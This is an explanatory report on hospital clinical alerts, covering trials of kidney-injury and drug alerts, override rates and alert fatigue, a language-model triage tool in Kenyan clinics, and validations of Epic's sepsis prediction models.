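It is less certain whether these alerts needed to be hard stops, because only four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft stop. Three favored the hard stop, including one in which it saved money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found that both alerts were better than none but no different from each other. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so the review doesn't show how often a hard stop causes the kind of delay that ended Strom's trial.

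Some clinicians also found ways around the blocks. In one study, a hospital's note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Documentation didn't increase, and users reported avoiding the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered an alert. In a third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory information in the record.

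Entering a false value to satisfy the software is worse than an ordinary override in one respect, because it hides a disagreement that the hospital could otherwise review. The next clinician may then treat the patient based on that value. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance of this kind. Projects with better acceptance had usually involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints, and one attributed its acceptance to using hard stops rarely.

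### Do interruptive alerts help patients?

Most of these studies count clicks, orders or notes. The best evidence on whether patients benefit comes from trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, an abrupt fall in kidney function that is common in hospital and often goes unnoticed. NHS England required such an alert in its hospitals' laboratory systems in 2015, according to *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*.

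The first randomized trial was at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the 1,201 patients whose clinicians received an alert fared no differently from the 1,192 who had usual care. It also reports that the alert did not change the number of kidney consultations or the number of kidney-damaging drugs prescribed.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, larger trial with 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the pop-up came with an order set for kidney imaging, blood tests and urine tests, and clinicians in the alert group ordered urine tests and intravenous fluids more often. Patients didn't benefit, as 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group died, needed dialysis or suffered worsening kidney injury within 14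 days (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

The results were more troubling in the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. Physician's Weekly gives the death rates there as 15.6% with the alert and 8.6% without it. The researchers had planned in advance to examine each hospital separately, but two hospitals with 13% of the patients can still show a large gap by chance, particularly when the overall result is neutral. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson said the team had no clear explanation and wondered whether doctors had given too much fluid or become distracted.

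The possible harm was unexpected. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, a later analysis of the same trial, notes that patients did not have to give consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. Strom's ethics board had expected an obvious benefit from a display that instead delayed treatment. In both cases, people had judged the display by what it was meant to do, and only a controlled trial revealed the problem.

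One response was to give more specific advice. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested a pop-up that appeared only if a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug from one of three classes that might make it worse. The trial included 5,060 patients in four hospitals. Clinicians stopped at least one such drug within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group. Death, dialysis or worsening injury occurred in 23.1% and 25.3% of patients, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01).

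The three classes had very different support in the guidelines:

| Drug class | International guidance in kidney injury | Stopped with alert | Stopped with usual care | Death, dialysis or worsening injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) | Stop | 82% | 79% | No clear benefit |
| Renin-angiotensin inhibitors, for blood pressure and heart failure | Consider stopping | 71% | 62% | No clear benefit |
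| Proton pump inhibitors, for stomach acid | No advice on routine stopping | 22% | 17% | 27% with alert, 31% without |

The alert had the least effect on painkillers, where the guidance was strongest, because doctors were already stopping most of them. It had the largest effect, nine percentage points, on renin-angiotensin inhibitors, where experts disagree about whether stopping helps. That change had no measurable benefit for patients, although the trial found no sign of harm to their blood pressure or breathing. An interruptive alert can therefore change decisions for which a doctor's judgment about the patient is as good a guide as the rule.

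The apparent benefit for patients on proton pump inhibitors is also hard to attribute to the advice. The researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the effect. The rest might come from extra attention to sicker patients, or the whole result might be due to chance.

Adding a set of recommended treatments to an alert hasn't solved the problem either. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 2,208 patients in Nanjing, China. Clinicians in the alert group diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but short-term kidney function and other outcomes were no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts,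 but patients also received more dialysis.

Kidney injury may be an unusually hard case, since noticing it earlier doesn't give doctors a specific cure. Alerts about a drug someone is about to prescribe can help patients more directly. The review by Bell and colleagues includes a randomized trial from the Netherlands in which warnings about drug interactions reduced high-risk combinations and shortened stays in intensive care, and a Canadian primary care trial that found a lower risk of injury. Of the 11 studies in the review that reported patient outcomes, seven found a benefit. But most of the 69 studies fell short on the reviewers' quality criteria, and only two of the 13 randomized trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

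### When to interrupt

The argument for interrupting is that clinicians can't use advice they haven't seen. The Vanderbilt trial strongly supports this, because both arms had the same model and message. An icon in a side panel is little better than no advice when a busy doctor will miss something that needs action during the visit unless interrupted.

The main drawback of an interruptive alert is the attention it takes from clinicians. Boettcher and colleagues found that clinicians took a median of seven seconds to answer the sinusitis alert, which fired 3,037 times in four months across a large health system. At that speed, the alert took about six hours of clinicians' time in total. Rochester's COVID alert fired about 8,200 times a week, so at the same speed it would have taken 16 hours every week. The Rochester team also cites a study in which interruptions raised nurses' chance of errors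 in giving medication by more than 12%. Each unhelpful pop-up may add to alert fatigue as well.

A sensible default is to put advice inside the task where it applies and to interrupt only if people miss it there and the consequences are serious. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* similarly thought that an alert should interrupt in proportion to how critical the problem is and take account of what the clinician is doing at the time. The study also helps explain why hospitals often depart from this. Clinicians wanted alerts to change care and improve outcomes. Administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital meet a regulation or respond to a safety incident, so they could keep counting a pop-up as a success even if everyone dismissed it.

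### When a block is defensible

A soft stop leaves the final decision with the clinician, so a wrong alert wastes some time and may persuade the clinician to change a correct order. A hard stop turns a wrong alert into a wrong decision unless somebody can lift it. A hard stop is therefore best judged by how many correct decisions it would obstruct for each wrong one it prevented.

In the reviewed alerts from the Seoul emergency department, physicians had rightly overridden 340 and wrongly overridden 15. A block that nobody could bypass would have prevented all 15 errors but obstructed 340 appropriate orders. It would have been worthwhile only if the average error did more than 20 times as much harm as the average obstruction. That may be true for some drugs, but a hospital would have to show it for each rule.

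The clearest candidates for a block are orders that almost no patient could need, such as a dose ten times the maximum because of a misplaced decimal point. A block is also reasonable when wrongly stopping an order does little harm. A doctor who can't repeat yesterday's blood test can usually call the laboratory, and the patient loses at most a few hours. The warfarin combination was dangerous, but it met neither condition because some patients needed both drugs and couldn't safely wait.

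Risk scores are poor grounds for blocking an order. At Vanderbilt, the average flagged patient had an estimated 3.4% chance of attempting suicide in the next month, which is a fair reason to prompt a conversation. But even if the model was perfectly calibrated, more than 96% of the patients affected by a block based on the score would not have made an attempt in that month.

If a hospital uses a hard stop, someone with the authority to lift it has to be available at any hour, and urgent treatment should be able to go ahead while the prescriber discusses the order with that person. The hospital should also follow the patients whose orders it blocked, not just count the orders that disappeared. Strom's team found the four delayed treatments because it was watching for unintended consequences. If it had looked only at prescribing figures, it could have counted those patients as successes.

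## Why are most alerts overridden, and what reduces the burden?

Clinicians override most drug alerts in most studies that count overrides. The usually quoted range, 49% to 96%, comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found only nine studies that reported override rates. Poly and colleagues later reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range.

Clinicians also receive a large number of alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews at a Boston hospital, cites a large academic health system where interruptive inpatient alerts fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds per alert, enough time to recognize and close a familiar pop-up but not to check the patient's record.

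### What counts as an override

Override rates vary partly because researchers count overrides differently. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts that prescribers were free to reject. In about half of the studies, researchers counted clicks inside the pop-up, so a doctor who closed the window and then lowered the dose on the ordering screen was counted as having overridden the alert. In the others, researchers searched the patient's record for a later change and counted that as acceptance. Teams led by Woods, Slight and McCoy each used both methods, which gave very different results.

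| Study | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, counting later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Counting clicks misses corrections that doctors make outside the alert window, while searching the record overstates the alert's effect by including changes they would have made anyway.

HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report, describes a study by McCoy's team of an alert about medications for patients with acute kidney injury. Clinicians first overrode 400 of 487 alerts (82%), but within 24 hours they had changed or stopped the drug in 228 cases (47%). Reviewers judged 391 of the alerts (80%) appropriate to display and the clinician's response inappropriate in only 82 cases (17%). It isn't clear how many of the 228 changes the alert caused. In a later trial of medication-targeted kidney alerts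 by Wilson and colleagues, clinicians stopped a targeted drug within a day for more than half of the patients even without an alert.

McCoy's alerts and the Seoul alerts had fairly similar override rates (82% and 93%), but reviewers approved of 80% of McCoy's alerts and only 7% of the Seoul alerts. So a hospital can't tell from the override rate whether it has a good alert that doctors act on later or a bad one that they rightly ignore.

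The override rate also depends on whether postponed alerts count as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%, so the rate is either 60% or 74%. Some researchers also count an alert as accepted when the prescriber keeps the order but promises to monitor the patient. Hussain and colleagues cite a study by Slight's team that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

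### Why a good model can produce mostly false alarms

Many overrides are correct because many alerts are wrong. Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alerts when the condition is rare. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have the condition. It correctly flags 16 of those 20 patients and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Clinicians receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 14%.

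A clinician who judged all 114 of these alerts correctly would override 98 of them (86%), which is well within the range of override rates that researchers usually present as a problem.

Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings for the same model.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | PPV |
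|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds four more patients but adds 49 false alarms, or about 12 for each additional patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds only two more patients and adds 98 false alarms, or 49 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and whether clinicians will still read the alerts when 92% of them are false.

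The same model has a much higher PPV where the condition is common. If 20% of the 1,000 patients had it, the middle threshold would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%. For a drug alert, the "condition" is an order that someone should change, and such orders can be rare even among those that match a rule.

The people who set alert thresholds have reason to set them low, because a missed case can lead to an investigation, while a false alarm takes a few seconds and nobody is held responsible for it. In the Boston interviews, members of the committees that approve alerts described a preference for over-alerting, partly because their colleagues feared that a missed case would lead to a safety incident or a citation from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Some colleagues also didn't trust clinicians to do the right thing without a pop-up. An information systems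 employee considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

### Too many alerts, or too many bad ones?

Alert fatigue could arise from overload, when clinicians get more messages than they can attend to and skip useful ones along with the rest. It could also arise from learned irrelevance, when clinicians stop reading a particular alert because they have found that it is nearly always wrong or concerns something they have already dealt with. A clinician in the Boston study gave the example of itching, which opioids can cause. Someone had long ago entered it as an allergy, so every opioid order brought up a warning that the clinician had to dismiss again.

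If clinicians override alerts because there are too many, cutting almost any of them should help clinicians notice the rest. If they override specific alerts because they have learned to distrust them as irrelevant, the hospital has to fix or remove those alerts.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Workload, measured by numbers of patients and visits, made no clear difference to whether clinicians accepted reminders. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against clinicians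 gradually becoming numb to them.

The effect of additional reminders in a visit points to overload. The effect of repeats fits both explanations, since a repeated reminder takes up attention and may also concern something the clinician has already considered and declined. The study was also observational, and following every reminder may make the least sense for the patients who trigger many of them.

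*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. If general fatigue were the cause, clinicians would probably override all types of alert at similar rates. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may instead have underestimated these alerts, perhaps because of poor design. If so, showing the severity more clearly might help more than making the alerts rarer, which could remove warnings that patients need.

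Few studies can settle this question because researchers rarely define alert fatigue precisely enough to detect it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were inappropriate. A project that claims to have reduced alert fatigue may therefore have shown only that fewer alerts fired. Ray and colleagues recommend identifying fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires judging a sample of responses early on and again later.

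Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued isn't a good substitute. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some interviewees reported less fatigue from useless alerts, and one explained that staff didn't tire of the alerts because they didn't rely on them. A hospital's survey could therefore show little fatigue even if its alerts no longer have any effect.

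### Switching alerts off

Removing an alert is the most direct way to reduce the burden, and the only benefit lost is the prevention of errors the alert was catching. In the Seoul sample, physicians followed 27 of the 382 alerts. Subtracting from the reviewers' verdicts shows that 13 of those responses were appropriate and 14 were not. Switching off these alerts would have prevented about as many good decisions as bad ones and spared physicians 382 messages. The numbers are small and the reviewers often disagreed, but these results give no reason to keep those rules as they were.

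At McCoy's hospital the same decision would probably have been a mistake, since reviewers approved of most of the alerts that clinicians overrode at first. High override rates can also coexist with some benefit. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, although most of the studies were weak. A hospital should therefore choose alerts for removal by reviewing a sample of patients' records, and use the override rate only to decide which alerts to examine.

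Hussain and colleagues report that hospitals find removing alerts hard to justify because of safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups. Disabling an alarm can be dangerous. They cite a 1997 plane crash before which control tower staff had turned off a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings. Bureaucracy was also an obstacle in Boston, where changing an alert could take several months of committee meetings. An information systems employee admitted that the hospital had fallen behind on reviewing old alerts.

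Suppressing repeated alerts, as the safety-net health system did with its four-hour lockout, is a more cautious option, and Ancker's results suggest it would help.

### Sending the alert to someone else

Hussain and colleagues compared the common design, a pop-up that interrupts the prescriber, with several alternatives, using the 22 studies that had searched records for later changes. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice from these pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice from other designs. Tiering alerts by severity, offering shortcuts to a corrected order and requiring a reason did not appear to raise acceptance. Only role tailoring did. In these studies, that meant sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

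The evidence for tailoring alerts by role is weaker than it appears. Only four of the systems sent alerts to pharmacists, and those covered areas such as antibiotics and dosing in kidney disease, where doctors often consult pharmacists anyway. The statistical test compared pop-ups with all seven alternatives combined, including two that used fax or mail, and the reviewers identified role tailoring by looking at a plot. The systems also ran in different hospitals, so the alerts may have differed in quality.

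A pharmacist who screens alerts changes both which warnings reach the prescriber and who delivers them. In the earlier example, suppose a pharmacist reads all 114 alerts and passes on 15 of the 16 true ones and 15 of the 98 false ones. The prescriber now gets 30 warnings, half of them right, so acceptance should rise even if the prescriber's judgment is unchanged. But someone still has to read all 114 alerts, and the prescriber isn't told about one patient who needed attention. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that pharmacists may be more polite than an on-screen warning in red capitals, and that delegation leaves doctors free to think about the case. Acceptance could therefore also rise for social reasons, whether or not the advice is better.

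Tailoring alerts by role makes most sense when someone other than the doctor can resolve the problem. One Boston clinician asked why a doctor had to order antiseptic wipes for a patient with a central line when a nurse could do it. An alert like that could go only to the nurse.

### Asking for a reason, or filtering with a model

Requiring a reason for an override adds work each time a clinician correctly rejects an alert, so it can reduce the burden only if the software uses the answer. Boston clinicians complained that it often didn't. One described documenting the allergy and writing the pharmacy a note about the override, only for the alert to appear again. If giving a reason silenced the alert for that patient until something relevant changed, clinicians would have some incentive to answer truthfully. Otherwise, they gain nothing by choosing the true reason over the quickest one, and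 the hospital learns little from the reasons they give.

A model could also take over part of the pharmacist's job by suppressing alerts that don't fit the patient. A Boston clinician hoped that a language model could interpret an alert in the context of the whole chart. A filter that removed three-quarters of the 98 false alerts and one of the 16 true ones would raise the PPV from 14% to about 38%. However, clinicians would never see the discarded true alert, so the hospital would have to keep checking a sample of suppressed alerts. It would also need to measure the filter's errors on its own patients, since those errors are easy to miss in an override log.

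### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Tiering keeps more of the advice available but interrupts clinicians only for the most serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya that uses a language model to choose the tier. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever the officer finishes a field such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color indicating the tier, a reason and a suggested action.

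- Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical issue and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge, though the clinician can then leave everything as it was.

The team developed this display by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The first automatic version showed only red alerts. Clinicians would wait in case a warning was coming, so the team added the green checkmark. Red alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared too often, so the team relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

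Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from January to April 2025. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the raters and employs several of the authors.

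The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference far longer than the few seconds a pop-up takes. Korom and colleagues think clinicians spent the extra minutes responding to the tool's advice.

At first clinicians largely ignored the red warnings. The team tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last rating of some part of the visit was still red. It could calculate this for the comparison group too, because the software also ran there, with its ratings hidden. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that the warnings were changing little. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% in the group that saw the ratings and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

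This looks like a success for the display, but much of it may have come from the coaching. And pressing clinicians to clear red warnings is only sensible if the warnings are right. The physicians' ratings give some idea of how often they were:

| Final color | Visits with a history-taking error | Visits with a testing error | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
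| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colors sorted visits in the right order for history, diagnosis and treatment, but were uninformative about the choice of tests. In 54% of the visits left in red for diagnosis, the physicians found no clinically meaningful diagnostic error, so many of the clinicians who rejected those warnings may have been right. Yet by the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians with the tool left no visit in red. A third of the visits marked green for treatment still contained a treatment error.

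Clinicians can also clear a red warning by writing more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians rated the notes without seeing the patients, so part of the measured improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better documentation. The share of visits in which the first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before any warning, although the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the model would not mark red.

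A later randomized trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters in 16 Penda clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians again rated diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. It also describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinical officer suspected a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate, a potentially serious finding, in yellow, the tier that clinicians may ignore. The message led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

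Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% less common with the tool, but they were so rare in both groups that the difference could be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

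## What happened when hospitals switched on sepsis alerts?

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, so a warning a few hours ahead could save lives. Such a warning is hard to get right because no reliable test for sepsis exists, its early signs resemble those of other illnesses, and clinicians often suspect it before the patient meets the formal definition.

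Clinicians can suspect sepsis several hours before a patient meets the formal definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read case descriptions based on eight real patients. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current international definition. Many developers train their models to predict when a patient will meet this definition or a similar one, so an alert can come before that point and still be too late to give the doctor new information.

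### Did the Epic model spot sepsis before doctors did?

Epic Systems, a large EHR company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%). That leaves 843 correct flags, a positive predictive value of 12%. Most of the correct flags gave doctors little new information, because only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics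 in time, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, meaning there was a 63% chance that it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported a much better result. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

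Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time. Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, counted as signs of treatment.

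| Scores included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the definition and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is almost the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient. This matters because in 84.8% of the septic hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

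Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions of sepsis, since antibiotic orders were among its inputs. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because they also built a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. Less information is available early in a stay, and the cases doctors haven't yet recognized may also be the hardest for software to detect.

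Secondary accounts often misquote these results. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* presents the AUROCs as accuracy percentages. Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The model actually flagged 79% of septic patients over the whole stay and 20% before any sign of treatment.

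An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and found that it improved patients' outcomes. The objection is reasonable, since a study of old records can't show what happens when staff respond to an alert. But the results from live use are mixed. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a small randomized project at one hospital in which patients whose care included the Epic score spent more days alive and out of hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

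The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

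### The current version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital adjusts to its own past patients before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients. More importantly, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

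Most of the second version's alerts are still wrong, although the most serious criticism of the first version doesn't seem to apply to it. With the threshold set to find 60% of septic patients, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, or roughly three to seven false alerts for each true one. Clinicians who see a high score also want to know whether sepsis is close, but only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came within the four hours before a patient met the definition of sepsis.

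The score needed to find 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. Epic advised leaving them out because early scores are unstable without a blood count, but the figures therefore don't cover some of the patients who become ill fastest.

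The new version was already sending live alerts during the study, which may have made it look slightly better. The researchers' definition of suspected infection required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the alert could then count as a correct prediction. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first. A hospital that says it uses "the Epic sepsis model" could therefore mean either of two very different tools.

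### Who received the alert, and what they did

Accuracy tests don't show how staff responded. Four deployments give some idea, and they differ in almost every aspect of the display.

In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed doctors in training at Penn State's hospital about a rule-based pop-up alert. Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a machine-learning model, in two emergency departments in San Diego. SCREEN, a randomized trial summarized by Critical Care Reviews, tested a simple rule-based alert without AI on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. An earlier randomized trial at a single US academic hospital sent alerts as text messages to pagers.

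| Deployment | Recipient and display | Expected response | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | Anyone treating an adult patient; pop-up on opening the chart | Open a treatment "advisor", give a reason for not treating, or carry on | 9 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert had ever used the advisor |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse; pop-up on opening the chart, with the model's main reasons | Choose "no infection suspected", "treatment in progress" or "will notify MD immediately" | Chose to notify a physician for about 55% of alerts; left 5.9% unanswered |
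| SCREEN | Ward nurses and physicians; alert in the EHR | Assess the patient at the bedside, then test and treat as needed | Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%; 14% had a lactate test within 12 hours |
| US pager trial | A roving intensive-care nurse, and the physician on medical services; message with the bed number and vital signs | Go to the bedside and discuss the next steps | Ordered new antibiotics within 3 hours for 35.0% of patients, against 36.7% without the alert |

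Clinicians who acknowledge an alert don't necessarily act on it. In SCREEN, staff acknowledged alerts for nearly three-quarters of flagged patients, but few of those patients had a lactate test soon afterward. Some may not have needed one. The COMPOSER figure is also weaker evidence of action than it looks, because a nurse who clicks "will notify MD immediately" has only stated an intention. The San Diego nurses could at least contact the physician through a chat function inside the alert. In the Vanderbilt suicide-screening trial, clinicians who chose to screen a patient from the pop-up documented no assessment about half the time.

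The nurses may also have passed on many false alerts. In earlier tests, COMPOSER's PPV was 20.1% at the chosen threshold. If that held in practice, about 47 of the 235 alerts each month were right, but nurses said they would notify a physician for roughly 129. They were probably filtering out some false alarms and passing on the rest as a precaution, which is sensible when a missed case can be fatal.

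At Penn State, 62 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert (77.5%) found it unhelpful. Of the 67 who disliked the alert, the advisor or both, 50 said the alert fired for patients who were clearly not septic and 46 said it fired for patients already under treatment. Forty percent wanted an alert that didn't interrupt them, and 31% wanted the hospital to remove both tools. Some of the frustration was avoidable. Trainees could silence the alert for a time by choosing a reason for not treating, but the screen didn't show this and 36 of the 80 didn't know. Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited replied, and people annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to answer. Still, the trainees complained about the same problem found in the Michigan data, where many alerts were false and many of the true ones were for patients doctors were already treating.

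### Why a confirmed alert isn't proof of benefit

In the interface of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, clinicians can confirm an alert if they think the patient has sepsis or dismiss it if they don't. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an evaluation by Roy Adams and colleagues in five hospitals over two years. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

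All 6,877 patients had a TREWS alert, so the analysis compares patients whose doctors agreed quickly with patients whose doctors didn't. This doesn't show that TREWS saved patients, because the analysis included no one treated without the system.

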